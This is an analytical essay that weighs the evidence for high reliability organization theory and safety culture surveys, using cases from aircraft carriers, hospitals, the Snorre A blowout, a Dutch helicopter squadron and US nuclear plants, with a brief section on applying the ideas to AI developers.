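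This seems to be a good defense of field studies as a source of ideas, but it is a weaker defense of telling other organizations to copy what the researchers saw. A mechanism can be real and still make little difference to the accident rate, or have side effects that cancel its benefits. For example, a dozen people listening for errors may catch more of them, or each may pay less attention because the others are listening.

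### Near misses and definitions

*The Limits of Safety*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examines near-accidents with US nuclear weapons. By outcomes alone, the organizations that handle these weapons would qualify as highly reliable, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. But Sagan found an alarming collection of close calls. He also argued that backup systems can have side effects, making an organization more complicated and therefore less safe.

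Leveson and colleagues admire the book but point out that it can support either side. A pessimist can read it as evidence that everyone has been lucky, and an optimist as evidence that the defenses worked well. The clean record can't show which of them is right. Suppose there had been 20 close calls, each with the same chance of ending in a detonation. The probability of escaping all 20 times would be 12% if that chance was 10%, 82% if it was 1%, and 98% if it was 0.1%. The record is therefore some evidence against the 10% figure, but it barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, a tenfold difference in risk.

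Near misses are still useful because they can be counted when there are no disasters. But the counts are subject to reporting bias, since an organization that looks harder will find more near misses. The carriers kept no record of errors that the crew corrected, so ships that caught many errors and ships that made few would have looked the same in the records.

Backup systems also provide one of the comparisons that the original studies lacked, because organizations that failed had them too. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal behind the first in its booster rockets. Leveson and colleagues explain that officials launched in cold weather partly because they trusted this backup, and both seals failed. In their view, duplication works well against random failures of individual parts, which is what the carriers used it for, but badly against design errors, which can defeat all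 the copies at once. If they are right, "use redundancy" is poor advice without an account of what is likely to go wrong.

Critics have also complained that nobody can say clearly which organizations belong in the category. In 1990 Roberts proposed counting the times an organization could have failed with catastrophic consequences but did not. If the count was in the tens of thousands, the organization was highly reliable. This test is easy to pass. A commuter who meets 50 oncoming cars on each of 250 working days has 12,500 chances of a head-on collision every year, so even an ordinary driver would qualify within a few years. In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins includes the theory of high reliability organizations among several that are widely cited but problematic. The theory is supposed to explain why these organizations perform so well, so it needs a way to identify them that doesn't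 depend on researchers' opinions.

Rochlin proposed a different approach in 1993, using six criteria that Roberts still considers fairly clear. Most concern the demands on an organization rather than its record. For example, the organization must stay reliable to be allowed to operate, and it is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error. Researchers could use these criteria to draw up a list that included organizations that later failed, which would remove much of the problem with sampling on outcomes. In practice, Roberts writes, they still tend to start from organizations they think are or should be highly reliable. Roberts is also unhappy that "high reliability organization" has become a marketing label.

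### A hospital program that reported zero events

If the habits of aircraft carrier crews improve safety in general, they should work in other organizations. Leveson and colleagues doubt that they will, because the organizations originally studied had unusual advantages. La Porte and Paula Consolini had themselves written that people in these organizations had nearly full knowledge of the technical side of their work and that their technical processes were relatively stable. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of the activity, at least in peacetime, when a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. A company that competes by introducing new products has none of these advantages. The critics may overstate how simple life was on the carriers, since Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody could know every task involved in flight operations. But good habits are plausibly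 easier to keep up when the technology is familiar and no customers are waiting.

Hospitals have tried hardest to adopt the principles. The most striking result comes from Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa. In *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*, Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018) describe a program with seven elements, including short safety meetings called huddles, safety coaches, and awards for staff who caught errors. They report a steady drop in serious safety events over nine years. Raemon, who writes on the AI safety forum LessWrong, went through the study for *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) and reported that the events had fallen to zero, which Raemon found hard to believe.

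Cropper and colleagues tracked one health system before and after it introduced the program, and their summary mentions no comparison group. Without one, any other improvement over those nine years, such as better drugs or equipment, would look like an effect of the program. The hospitals introduced the seven elements together, so the results can't show which of them mattered. Four of the five authors worked for Genesis, which is another reason for caution.

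The way the hospitals counted events is a more serious weakness. According to Raemon, Genesis defined a serious safety event as a "deviation from the standard of care" that reached the patient and caused more than minor temporary harm. A case of serious harm therefore counted only if the health system's own risk specialists, managers and committee members decided that the care had fallen below the standard. Suppose staff report 20 cases of serious harm every year. If the committee finds substandard care in half of them, it records ten events. If it gradually becomes more lenient and finds substandard care in a tenth of them, it records two. Recorded events then fall by 80%, although patients suffer as much harm as before.

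There is no evidence that this happened at Genesis. But judgments about the standard of care are known to be inconsistent. Caplan and colleagues gave anesthesiologists identical cases with different injuries and found that their judgments changed with the injury. The Genesis reviewers also had an interest in seeing the program succeed. The hospitals depended on staff to report events, but had no formal process for training doctors to do so, and doctors mostly told nurses, who filed reports for them. Cropper and colleagues count a simultaneous rise in "safety success stories" as further evidence for the program. The rise probably shows that staff were taking part, but a staff member who wants to help could also report a success where someone else would have reported a failure.

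Counting deaths or laboratory-confirmed infections would leave less to the judgment of the people running the program. It would also help if outside reviewers scored a random mix of cases from the first and last years without knowing which period each came from.

Other hospital research has mixed results. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, compared 25 American children's hospitals from a single safety network. They did not choose the hospitals for their good records, so their sample suits this purpose better than the Berkeley group's. But they had invited 95 hospitals, and those that took part may have been unusual. Serious harm was not clearly less common at hospitals with higher overall scores for high reliability practices. The odds ratio was 0.91 (1 would mean no relation), with a margin of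 error from 0.78 to 1.05. Hospitals that scored higher on the safety culture part of the questionnaire did have less harm, with an odds ratio of 0.63. This is encouraging for safety culture, but it is one positive result from several tests on a small sample.

Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies of high reliability programs and kept 11 of the 3,305 records they found. They conclude that the programs are associated with better patient safety. However, they did not assess the quality of the studies, and five of the 11 studies surveyed hospitals or staff only once. One study that used a comparison group, at hospitals for US veterans, found no significant difference in serious safety events.

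### Doubts about AI developers

Raemon turned to this research to find out whether it could help companies working on AI models too dangerous to run carelessly. After about ten hours of reading, Raemon thought some of the principles made sense but was unsure how much evidence supported them. *Managing the Unexpected* recommends many changes to an organization's culture, but Raemon could not find its authors reporting that "we tried these interventions and it worked". The complaint seems fair, because the book grew out of research on organizations that already had the habits when the researchers arrived. Such research can't show what happens when someone introduces those habits on purpose.

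Raemon's main doubt about transfer is that AI research lacks quick, regular feedback. A carrier crew does roughly the same thing over and over, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident quickly. An AI developer might train a model in an unsafe way and see no harm for months, or none until it builds a later, more capable model. Staff who are preoccupied with failure need failures to examine, and a carrier crew has hundreds of chances a day to find a small one in the arresting gear alone.

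Deference to expertise could also make an AI developer less safe if it means giving decisions to the leading technical expert, because the people who know most about building models don't necessarily think most carefully about how models could cause harm. On an aircraft carrier the two kinds of knowledge usually go together, because being good at landing aircraft includes landing them without a crash.

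Raemon thought that activities such as designing new aircraft or doing biological research on dangerous organisms might offer a closer parallel. These at least involve making something new. AI developers also lack the conditions that Leveson and colleagues found at the original sites. Nobody has nearly complete knowledge of how a frontier model works, the technology changes every few months, and the companies are competing to sell it. By Rochlin's criteria, an AI developer might not count as a high reliability organization even if it had a perfect record, because it improves its models largely by trial and error.

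Raemon later used the Genesis chart in a second post to estimate how long an AI developer would need to change its culture, treating the hospitals' progress as a rough minimum while assuming that the chart was "exaggerated and confused". The chart is weak evidence for that estimate. If the number of events fell partly because reviewers became more lenient, the chart doesn't show how long it takes to make an organization safer. Raemon then spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not emphasizing high reliability more, but the effort petered out. Anthropic afterwards published a policy for handling more capable models that seemed to Raemon to borrow from biosecurity, though Raemon was unsure whether it would have any real force.

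The doubts apply to some habits more than others. Leveson and colleagues point out that any member of a carrier's deck crew can be allowed to stop a landing because the crew can only call landings off, which is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come close to another plane that is taking off. An engineer who halts the training of an AI model is in a similar position to the deck crew, since the main losses are time and money. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies already rely on is more like abandoning a landing at a busy airport. A developer could reasonably adopt the carriers' rule for training but want a more careful procedure for withdrawal. Researchers could also record whether staff have the authority to order a stop, and how often they use it, without first deciding whether the company has a good culture.

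## Two safety culture surveys completed just before an accident

In two European cases, researchers happened to have a safety culture survey from before an organization's accident. Workers on a Norwegian oil platform answered one in 2003, and a gas blowout nearly destroyed the platform in November 2004. Members of a Dutch air force squadron answered another in September 2013, and one of their helicopters hit a light post the following month. In both cases, staff described a better safety culture than the accident investigators did. The researchers who made the comparisons concluded that such surveys are bad at predicting accidents. They may be right, but the results would look much the same if the surveys were fairly accurate and the investigators, who knew about the accidents, were too harsh.

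### The blowout on Snorre Alpha

Snorre Alpha (Snorre A) is a floating platform held by steel tethers in the northern North Sea. In 2003 the Norwegian oil company Statoil (now Equinor) became the third company to run it in about four years. On 28 November 2004 the crew was pulling old tubing out of a damaged well. As Lindberg explains in *Blowout on Snorre A*, the tubing acted like a piston and sucked gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through the seabed until the water under the platform seemed to boil. Helicopters took most of the 216 people on board to safety, and 35 stayed to pump heavy mud into the well. They stopped the gas the next morning, when their mud tanks were almost empty. Norway's petroleum safety regulator concluded that only chance and favorable circumstances had prevented a major accident.

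The regulator listed 28 breaches of the rules, 21 of which occurred onshore during planning. One of the worst lapses, described in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008), was the cancellation of a meeting about the risks. The planners had postponed the meeting until 19 November, then cancelled it because the rig became free early and work on the well began that day. Statoil's own inquiry blamed inadequate planning, a poor grasp of the risk and failure to follow the company's governing documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. Statoil then carried out a longer study with university researchers. One of its main conclusions, reported in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), was that the organization had not sufficiently welcomed objections and critical questions.

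Stian Antonsen's *Safety culture assessment* (2009) compared the investigations with the earlier survey, and Strauch's *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015) summarizes the results. The investigation, a later questionnaire and interviews with over 150 workers suggested that people followed procedures and reported incidents much less than staff had believed before the blowout. Antonsen thought the platform's employees might have become complacent and developed a blind spot. He argued that a questionnaire can't reveal the basic assumptions at the core of a culture, and that outsiders and insiders have to uncover them together.

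The survey's timing and coverage may explain some of the mismatch. It was at least ten months old when the blowout happened, and during those months Statoil was still absorbing the platform's organization and moving its drilling work to a new contractor. A survey on the platform may also have missed the people on land who made most of the planning errors.

### A maturity ladder in a helicopter squadron

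The Snorre survey asked staff to respond to statements on a five-point scale. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues wanted to know whether more detailed questions would predict better. They used a maturity ladder, a series of levels that an organization supposedly climbs as its safety culture improves. Ron Westrum had sorted organizations into three types by how information flows through them, and Patrick Hudson expanded these into five levels. On the Dutch questionnaire, each item offered five descriptions, one for each level, and staff chose the one that best fitted their workplace. One item on rule breaking offered roughly these choices:

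- Pathological: nobody cares about the rules as long as they don't get caught.
- Reactive: people can break rules unnoticed, especially if the last incident was a long time ago.
- Calculative: breaking a rule is unacceptable, even if the rule seems irrelevant.
- Proactive: some rule breaking is acceptable if the crew discusses it first.
- Generative: the squadron trusts crews to recognize when they should question a rule.

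The staff saw the descriptions in random order and without the labels. To write the questionnaire, the researchers reduced 129 indicators from earlier studies to nine and wrote 28 items to cover them. They also gave four other researchers the descriptions on cards, asked them to sort each set from worst to best, and changed a few wordings as a result. Of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members, 31 replied.

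The accident happened a few weeks later, at the end of a training flight. A marshaller directed the crew to a parking spot they considered too small, and they decided to park on the other side of a helicopter already parked there. The marshaller left in irritation, and the crew carried on alone. During a wide turn, the copilot noticed a light post, thought it was far enough away and didn't mention it. The pilot in command noticed it too but was concentrating on the edge of the parking area, and the rotor blades hit the post.

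Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had no part in the investigation. They matched each of its findings to the most similar item and level on their ladder. They dropped two of the nine indicators, the example set by senior staff and the use of rewards and punishments, because the investigators had reported nothing about them. The table shows the other seven.

| Topic | Most common answer to each item | What the investigators found | Level of the findings |
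|---|---|---|---|
| Rule breaking | generative (63%), proactive (45%) | crew used nonstandard radio calls and turned without clearance | calculative |
| Empowerment | generative (87%), generative (42%), proactive (53%) | crew refused the marshaller's spot and parked without help | nearly all generative |
| Balance of mission and safety | generative (52%), proactive (45%), generative (38%) | nobody saw the light posts as a risk or wrote up the site inspection | calculative or reactive |
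| Openness | generative (46%), generative (50%), proactive (48%), generative (42%) | crew cooperated well, but the copilot didn't mention the post | proactive to pathological |
| Awareness of own limits | proactive (55%), proactive (62%), proactive (74%), generative (73%) | crew had eaten and rested, but were distracted and irritated | mostly pathological |
| Learning lessons | pathological (39%), proactive (44%) | a similar accident had happened three years earlier | reactive |
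| Causes of accidents | calculative (35%), generative (65%), generative (41%), generative (54%) | crew could have identified the post as a danger | calculative or reactive |

For 20 of these 22 items, the most common answer was one of the top two levels. The investigators' findings mostly matched lower levels, and the researchers concluded that ladder assessments have little predictive value, except that they "inversely predict" what goes wrong.

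### Does the survey predict the opposite?

One squadron with one accident can't show that the surveys predicted the opposite. If they did, squadrons with higher scores would have more accidents, or at least more of the kinds they scored well on. The researchers chose the case because the accident happened to follow their survey, and they had no surveyed squadrons without accidents to compare it with. Antonsen's study of Snorre Alpha has the same limitation.

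Even a useful survey will often precede an accident at a high-scoring unit. Suppose 40 squadrons take one. Thirty of them score high, and three of those (10%) have an accident in the following year. Ten score low, and three of those (30%) have an accident. The survey is valuable as a warning, since the low-scoring squadrons have three times the risk. But half of the accidents happen in high-scoring squadrons, so a researcher who studies a single accident has an even chance of picking one where the survey looks badly wrong.

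The seven topics in the Dutch study don't show an inverse pattern either. The squadron did worst on learning lessons, where the most common answer about what happens after a safety report was that nothing changes. The investigators pointed out that a helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years before. The survey seems to have given an accurate warning on this topic.

The survey and the investigation agreed on empowerment. Most of the squadron said that everyone could judge safety for themselves and act on it, and the crew did so when they refused the parking spot. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues count this against the survey too, because they think the investigators found too much freedom. They also fault the survey on openness, because the investigators found too little of it. It is hard to see how a high-scoring survey could pass a test that counts both findings against it.

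The answers on rule breaking also fit the accident fairly well. Staff said crews could use their own judgment about rules, 32% said on another item that practice differed from what was on paper, and the crew then departed from several procedures. The mistake may lie in the ladder, which ranks this kind of trust in crews as the highest form of safety culture. Leveson and colleagues had a similar worry about rule breaking in high reliability organizations.

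The researchers' scoring of the investigation also has problems. Four of the six findings on rule breaking only state what the rules require, for example that a helicopter must keep at least five meters from obstacles. These findings show that the investigators expected people to follow the rules, but they don't show what the squadron usually did. The researchers scored nine findings about the crew's limits at the pathological level. One of these was that a crew member had kept an eye on a flapping tent, and "pathological" is a harsh label for a moment of distraction. The paper doesn't mention anyone repeating the scoring without knowing the survey results.

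Studies that include units without accidents give little support to the inverse claim. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) followed 28 offshore installations for a year after a survey and found more oil and gas leaks where scores were worse. Antonsen later co-wrote a broader test, *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016). It took three Norwegian installations that had had major close calls and compared their earlier scores with the industry average. Only one had scored below average a year before its close call.

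They call these results inconclusive, which is fair. If surveys were worthless, each installation would have had about an even chance of scoring below average, and the chance that at most one of the three did so would be 50%. If surveys were good enough that 70% of installations about to have a close call scored below average, that chance would still be 22%. The managers of the three installations would probably have seen nothing worrying in the results, but three cases are too few to show whether surveys work in general.

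### What the investigators knew

Both of the original comparisons judge the survey against the investigation. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite Antonsen's argument that investigations are more thorough and that an organization badly wants to find the cause of an accident. Staff may also rate themselves too favorably in a survey. But investigators always know the outcome, so hindsight may bias their findings.

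In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of real events, such as a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. He first told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, which was not always true. They rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and being told also changed which details they considered relevant. Most were unaware of the effect and overestimated what they would have foreseen without being told. This effect, called hindsight bias, is closely related to the bias that Caplan and colleagues found in anesthesiologists.

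Someone who didn't know about the collision would probably never have come up with some of the Dutch investigators' findings. For example, they concluded that direct contact between a crew member and the marshaller would have cleared up the misunderstanding and prevented the accident. If the rotor had missed the post by a meter, people might have seen the crew's refusal to use a cramped parking spot as an example of good judgment. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues say they minimized hindsight bias in their own study by using every finding in the report. This stops them from picking the most convenient findings, but it can't remove bias that was already in the report.

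On Snorre Alpha, people broke rules before the blowout and while they were fighting it. Company rules supported a full evacuation, but the platform's manager kept some of the crew on board and restored main power, which could have ignited the gas. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform, and the regulator praised the commitment of those who stayed. If the gas had ignited, investigators might well have listed the same decisions among the causes of a disaster.

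Hindsight is a much weaker explanation for what went wrong before the blowout than for the Dutch findings, which mostly concern a few minutes of inattention by one crew. The well that blew out was known to be damaged, and the planners cancelled a meeting on its risks. An outsider who read the plans on 19 November would have had good reason to object. The first breach had occurred more than a year earlier.

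Judging a culture from a list of errors is even more doubtful. *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) examines how Norway's petroleum regulator used the word "culture" in accident reports. After a fatal lifting accident in 2002, the investigators treated frequent rule violations as evidence of a poor culture, and also listed culture among the causes of the violations. This reasoning is circular, and the company can't learn anything from it that it couldn't learn from the list of violations. The regulator became much more cautious about using the term after companies and unions complained.

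Strauch, who worked for the US agency that investigates transport accidents, thinks investigators should examine what the company did and decided, explain how each error contributed to the accident, and draw cautious inferences about safety culture from that, rather than try to assess it directly. This would avoid the circular argument and make findings easier to check, though hindsight could still affect which decisions investigators call errors.

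The Norwegian navy lost the frigate Helge Ingstad in November 2018 after it collided with an oil tanker. An internal investigation suggested that complacency, and crews' overconfidence in one another, might be problems for the navy in general. *Exploring Organizational Safety Vulnerabilities on Naval Ships* (Kongsvik and Aalberg, 2022) examines this using a survey from January 2019, comparing 337 naval crew members with 7,435 people on other ships. The naval crews were less experienced, but they were also less confident in their colleagues' competence. On most questions about safety management and practices, the groups hardly differed. Kongsvik and Aalberg warn against drawing conclusions about a whole navy from one accident. Their survey can't show whether the investigation was right, because the crews answered two months after the collision, which may have shaken their confidence, and only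 51 of them served on frigates.

### Investigating uneventful days

To find out whether the surveys or the investigators were wrong, researchers would have to examine units without accidents as closely as units with them. Statoil did something like this after the blowout. It reviewed other parts of the company and, according to Equinor, found no similar weaknesses. But Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident* reports that the faults behind a 2016 incident largely matched those found after Snorre A and after another incident in 2010. Statoil's review may have missed faults that were common throughout the company, or investigators may find such faults wherever they look hard enough.

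A better comparison would start by surveying many squadrons. Whenever one had an accident, researchers would choose a few others with similar scores and similar flying but no accident. They would collect the same kinds of briefing notes, checklists and cockpit recordings from each squadron, and cut the recordings off before the outcome became clear. Some recordings of uneventful flights would have to end just as abruptly, so that reviewers couldn't guess which squadron had crashed. The reviewers, who wouldn't be told, would then count faults from a list written in advance.

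Suppose the reviewers found 12 faults per flight in the accident squadrons and four in the others. The investigators would have been right that something was wrong, and the survey would have failed to detect it. If the reviewers found about 12 faults per flight everywhere, the faults would be normal, and hindsight would have made them look like a weakness particular to the squadrons that crashed. The survey might still overrate all the squadrons. To check this, the reviewers could also score flights by low-scoring squadrons without accidents and see whether those flights had more faults than flights by high-scoring squadrons. These comparisons would need data from many accidents, since any crew can fly badly on a given day.

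A small part of the comparison would have been possible in the Dutch case. The investigators used the cockpit voice recorder to show that the crew had departed from the standard radio calls. Recordings from a few dozen ordinary flights could have shown whether other crews in the squadron did the same.

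## A survey of 63 US nuclear sites, followed for a year

The surveys on Snorre Alpha and in the Dutch squadron each covered a single workplace. In 2010 the US nuclear industry surveyed staff at almost every plant in the country, and researchers compared the answers with each plant's performance that year and the next. Plants with better survey scores did somewhat better in both years. But some of the performance measures are opinions, and the study doesn't show whether the survey helps predict performance once a plant's past record is known.

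### The survey and the performance measures

Morrow and colleagues worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, and for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry monitors itself. The survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen staff and long-term contractors, about 100 at each site, and 2,876 gave usable replies. The 63 sites were 97% of those operating in the country. One of the two missing sites asked not to take part because it was preparing for a different review, and an administrative error left out the other. Selection of sites on their outcomes is therefore not a concern.

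Staff rated their agreement with 110 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped 50 statements, some because they were repetitive or many people couldn't answer them, and sorted the other 60 into nine topics. A typical statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The average score was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Scores varied much more among people at the same plant than between plants. Judging from the test statistics in the paper, where someone worked explains only about 6% of the variation in overall scores. Averaging 46 replies per site evens out much of the variation among individuals, so the plants' overall scores were fairly stable.

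The table shows how the overall score correlated with eleven measures of performance. The NRC supplied the first seven and INPO the last four. Lower is better on every measure, so the correlations should be negative if the survey is useful. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Measure | Correlation with 2010 performance | Correlation with 2011 performance | Adjusted R², 2011 (all nine topics) |
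|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* | 0.06 |
| Allegations that staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* | 0.39 |
| Inspection findings traced to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Those findings that concern human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Those findings that concern identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* | 0.00 |
| Recurring themes in the findings | −0.23 | −0.26* | 0.04 |
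| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* | 0.00 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* | 0.15 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* | 0.11 |
| Industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

### How strong the correlations are

The overall score correlated significantly with six measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. For the significant correlations in 2011, that share ranged from 7% (for −0.26) to 20% (for −0.45), so most of the variation in plants' performance was unrelated to their survey scores.

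If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.30 means that a plant in the lower half of survey scores has about a 60% chance of being in the worse half for performance. At −0.45 the chance is 65%, and with no correlation it would be 50%.

With 63 sites, far more than there are AI developers, the margin of error around a correlation of −0.30 runs from about −0.06 to −0.51, so differences between the rows of the table may not mean much. Morrow and colleagues single out the industrial accident rate as the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year, and suggest that it is less relevant to safety culture. In 2010 there was no relation. But the 2011 correlation, −0.25, only just missed the threshold for significance, while the −0.26 for recurring themes just reached it. Scores for two of the nine topics, decision-making and questioning attitude, correlated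 significantly with accidents in 2011. The survey may predict injuries about as well as it predicts most of the other measures.

Morrow and colleagues also say that the correlations tended to be stronger within the same year, but that isn't true of the overall score. Its average correlation with the eleven measures was −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011.

### Two hundred and twenty comparisons

Ten scores (the overall score and the nine topics), eleven measures and two years give 220 correlations. If the scores were unrelated to the measures, about 11 of the correlations would be significant by chance. Instead, 97 were significant, and all 110 correlations with 2011 performance were negative, a consistent pattern that chance explains poorly.

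Still, these 220 correlations contain much less evidence than 220 independent ones would. Plants that scored well on one topic usually scored well on the others, and the score for management commitment correlated with the overall score at 0.98. The performance measures also overlap. Two of them are subsets of the inspection findings, a recurring theme usually requires at least four similar findings, and the NRC bases its level of oversight partly on findings. One bad round of inspections could therefore worsen five of the eleven measures.

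A stricter test uses only the correlations between the overall score and the eleven measures for 2011. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, a correlation would have to reach about 0.35. Only the correlations for chemical impurities and allegations meet that threshold.

One extreme plant can also distort a correlation. In 2010 a single site had 66 allegations, when the average was six, and that site accounts for about 80% of the variance in allegations. Questioning attitude was the topic most closely related to allegations, with a correlation of −0.41 in 2010. That site could have produced much of the correlation, but the link probably doesn't depend on it, because the correlation was −0.48 in 2011, when no site had more than 16 allegations.

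### Which answers matter?

Morrow and colleagues also used all nine topics together to predict each measure. They report that the topics accounted for 23–52% of the variance in most of the 2010 measures. By comparison, nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15% of the variance among 63 sites. Adjusted R² corrects for this, and can fall below zero when the predictors do worse than random numbers usually would. For 2011, it was zero or less for five of the eleven measures and reached 0.10 for only four.

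These figures are weaker evidence against the survey than they look, because the nine topics are so closely related that 63 sites are too few to separate their effects. For example, the overall score alone accounts for about 9% of the variance in the next year's NRC oversight, but the nine topics together account for none of it after the correction.

Oddly, among plants with similar answers on other topics, those whose staff thought more highly of their training had more allegations in 2011, as did those whose staff were more likely to say that safety came first. The likely explanation is that staff were mostly expressing a general opinion of the plant, and that the differences between topics were largely noise. A manager could use the overall score as a rough warning but couldn't use the topic scores to decide what to fix.

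Other studies differ on which survey answers matter. When Beus and colleagues pooled studies of later injuries, the most consistent predictor was how committed staff thought management was to safety, with a correlation of −0.30. Better ratings for safety procedures and for communication were associated with slightly more injuries, though only four small sets of results covered each.

At the chemical company that Payne and colleagues studied, 15 of the 288 correlations across all types of incident were significant, about as many as chance would produce. However, 14 of the 15 involved just two statements, about good housekeeping and the prompt correction of problems. Those two may have correlated with incidents more often because they describe things that staff can see. An operator knows whether the floor is dirty but may have to guess whether the site has good systems for preventing out-of-date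 drawings. The clustering could also be due to chance, because the same sites tend to have incidents year after year, so a chance link between one statement and a few bad sites would show up several times. Only five of the 15 correlations were with incidents after the survey.

### Outcomes that are also opinions

Inspectors use judgment when they trace a finding to a wider weakness. If a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, for example, the inspector may decide that the main cause was poor control of work across the plant. The NRC regards these categories of weakness as related to safety culture. A correlation between the survey and the findings therefore partly reflects agreement between staff and inspectors about the plant's culture. Both groups know the plant's recent history, so the halo effect could influence both.

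Reporting bias is also a risk. A plant that performs badly gets extra inspections, which give inspectors more chances to find faults. Two equally careless plants could have different numbers of findings because one was already getting extra inspections.

Allegations are even more closely tied to the survey, because they come from the same workforce. An engineer who believes that managers ignore problems will probably give them low marks and may also complain to the NRC, which counts an allegation before anyone has established whether it's true. The nine topics predicted allegations far better than any other outcome, but this may mainly show that a discontented workforce is still discontented a year later. A low count isn't always reassuring, since staff who fear retaliation may keep quiet.

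Shutdowns, chemical impurities and lost output depend much less on anyone's opinion. The overall score correlated significantly with all three in 2011, and its strongest correlation, −0.45, was with impurities, which a laboratory measures. This is the best evidence in the study that staff opinions predict more than other opinions. The study doesn't adjust for a plant's budget or the age of its equipment, so it doesn't show that culture reduces impurities.

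### Last year's record as a competing forecast

Almost half of 2010 had passed before anyone answered the survey, so staff may partly have been reporting a record that anyone could look up. Morrow and colleagues didn't control for 2010 performance when they analyzed 2011, and they don't report how closely the two years' figures matched. A partial correlation shows how much difference this could make. If S is the survey score, P the past record and N the next year's record, the correlation between S and N among sites with the same past record is

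(r_SN − r_SP × r_PN) / √[(1 − r_SP²)(1 − r_PN²)].

The survey's correlation with shutdowns was −0.37 in 2010 (r_SP) and −0.27 the next year (r_SN). If shutdown rates in the two years correlated at 0.5, controlling for the 2010 rate would shrink the next-year correlation from −0.27 to −0.11. For lost output, the same assumption would leave the correlation almost unchanged, at −0.30, because the survey was only weakly correlated with lost output in 2010. Past performance might therefore explain some of the results and not others, and the researchers had the data to check.

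Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, report the missing figures for a different industry. They used the same company's 2007 survey as Payne and colleagues, but with eight different questions, mostly about whether managers insist on safe working. They matched the answers at 42 sites with more than 14,000 incidents over four years. The rate of minor incidents (injuries that needed first aid at most, or damage of less than $10,000) in the year before the survey correlated at 0.90 with the rate in the year after it. The survey correlated at −0.23 with the earlier rate and −0.21 with the later one. Putting these numbers into the formula gives −0.01, so the survey would have told someone who already knew the earlier rate practically nothing more about the later one.

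For the more serious incidents, which included broken bones and damage of up to $150,000, a site's rate in the past year correlated with its rate in the next year at 0.71. The survey's correlation with the next year's rate was 0.08, meaning that sites with better scores had slightly more of these incidents.

This does not prove that culture is unimportant. If a site's culture has been the same for years, it has already influenced last year's incidents, so controlling for those incidents removes much of its effect. The calculation is about forecasting, and a company that wants to predict which of its sites will have the most minor injuries next year should look first at which had the most this year.

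### Surveys before and after injuries

Across 448 groups of workers, Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between survey scores and later injuries, which is close to the average in the nuclear study. The results varied a lot between studies, by more than chance would explain. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so the survey may predict nothing in some workplaces.

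Clarke's 2006 analysis found a stronger link between survey results and accidents when the survey came first, though later papers quote slightly different figures from it. Beus and colleagues give the correlation as −0.22 when the accidents came first and −0.33 when the survey did. Morrow and colleagues give the second figure as 0.35 (without the minus sign) and say it came from only six studies, compared with 25 for the first.

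The two analyses may differ because they treated individual workers differently. Beus and colleagues found 32 results that compared individuals' past injuries with their survey answers, with an average correlation of only −0.16, but just one that compared individuals' answers with later injuries. An analysis that mixes individuals and groups, as Clarke's did, therefore adds many weak results to the studies in which accidents came before the survey. This could make surveys seem to correlate more strongly with later accidents than with past ones, even if there is no such difference among groups. On either set of figures, a group's survey accounts for roughly 6–12% of the variance in later accidents.

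That range comes mainly from minor injuries. Only two of the sets of results in which the survey came before the injuries were limited to injuries serious enough that US employers must record them. They covered 50 groups, and the average correlation was −0.08. These results don't show that surveys predict worse injuries, but there is too little data to show that they don't. An official audit cited by Beus and colleagues also suggests that workers may leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly for fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. If workers hide more injuries at badly run sites, those sites would look safer in the records than they are, and the survey would look less accurate than it is.

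Studies that followed the same workplaces for longer are inconclusive. Morrow and colleagues describe one that covered 13 offshore oil and gas installations. The correlations were in the expected direction but not significant, and they were much weaker in the second year. Neal and Griffin followed groups of workers for five years. Safety climate was related to later motivation and behavior, and unsafe behavior was related to accidents the following year, but climate did not predict the following year's accidents. Bergman and colleagues add that climate in the second year did predict accidents in the fifth, though not in the third or fourth. A three-year delay is hard to explain, so this may well be a coincidence.

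Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2019), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, treat safety climate as an established predictor and compare general questionnaires with industry-specific ones. The choice could matter, but a company would still need to know whether either kind predicts better than its own records.

### How quickly a survey goes out of date

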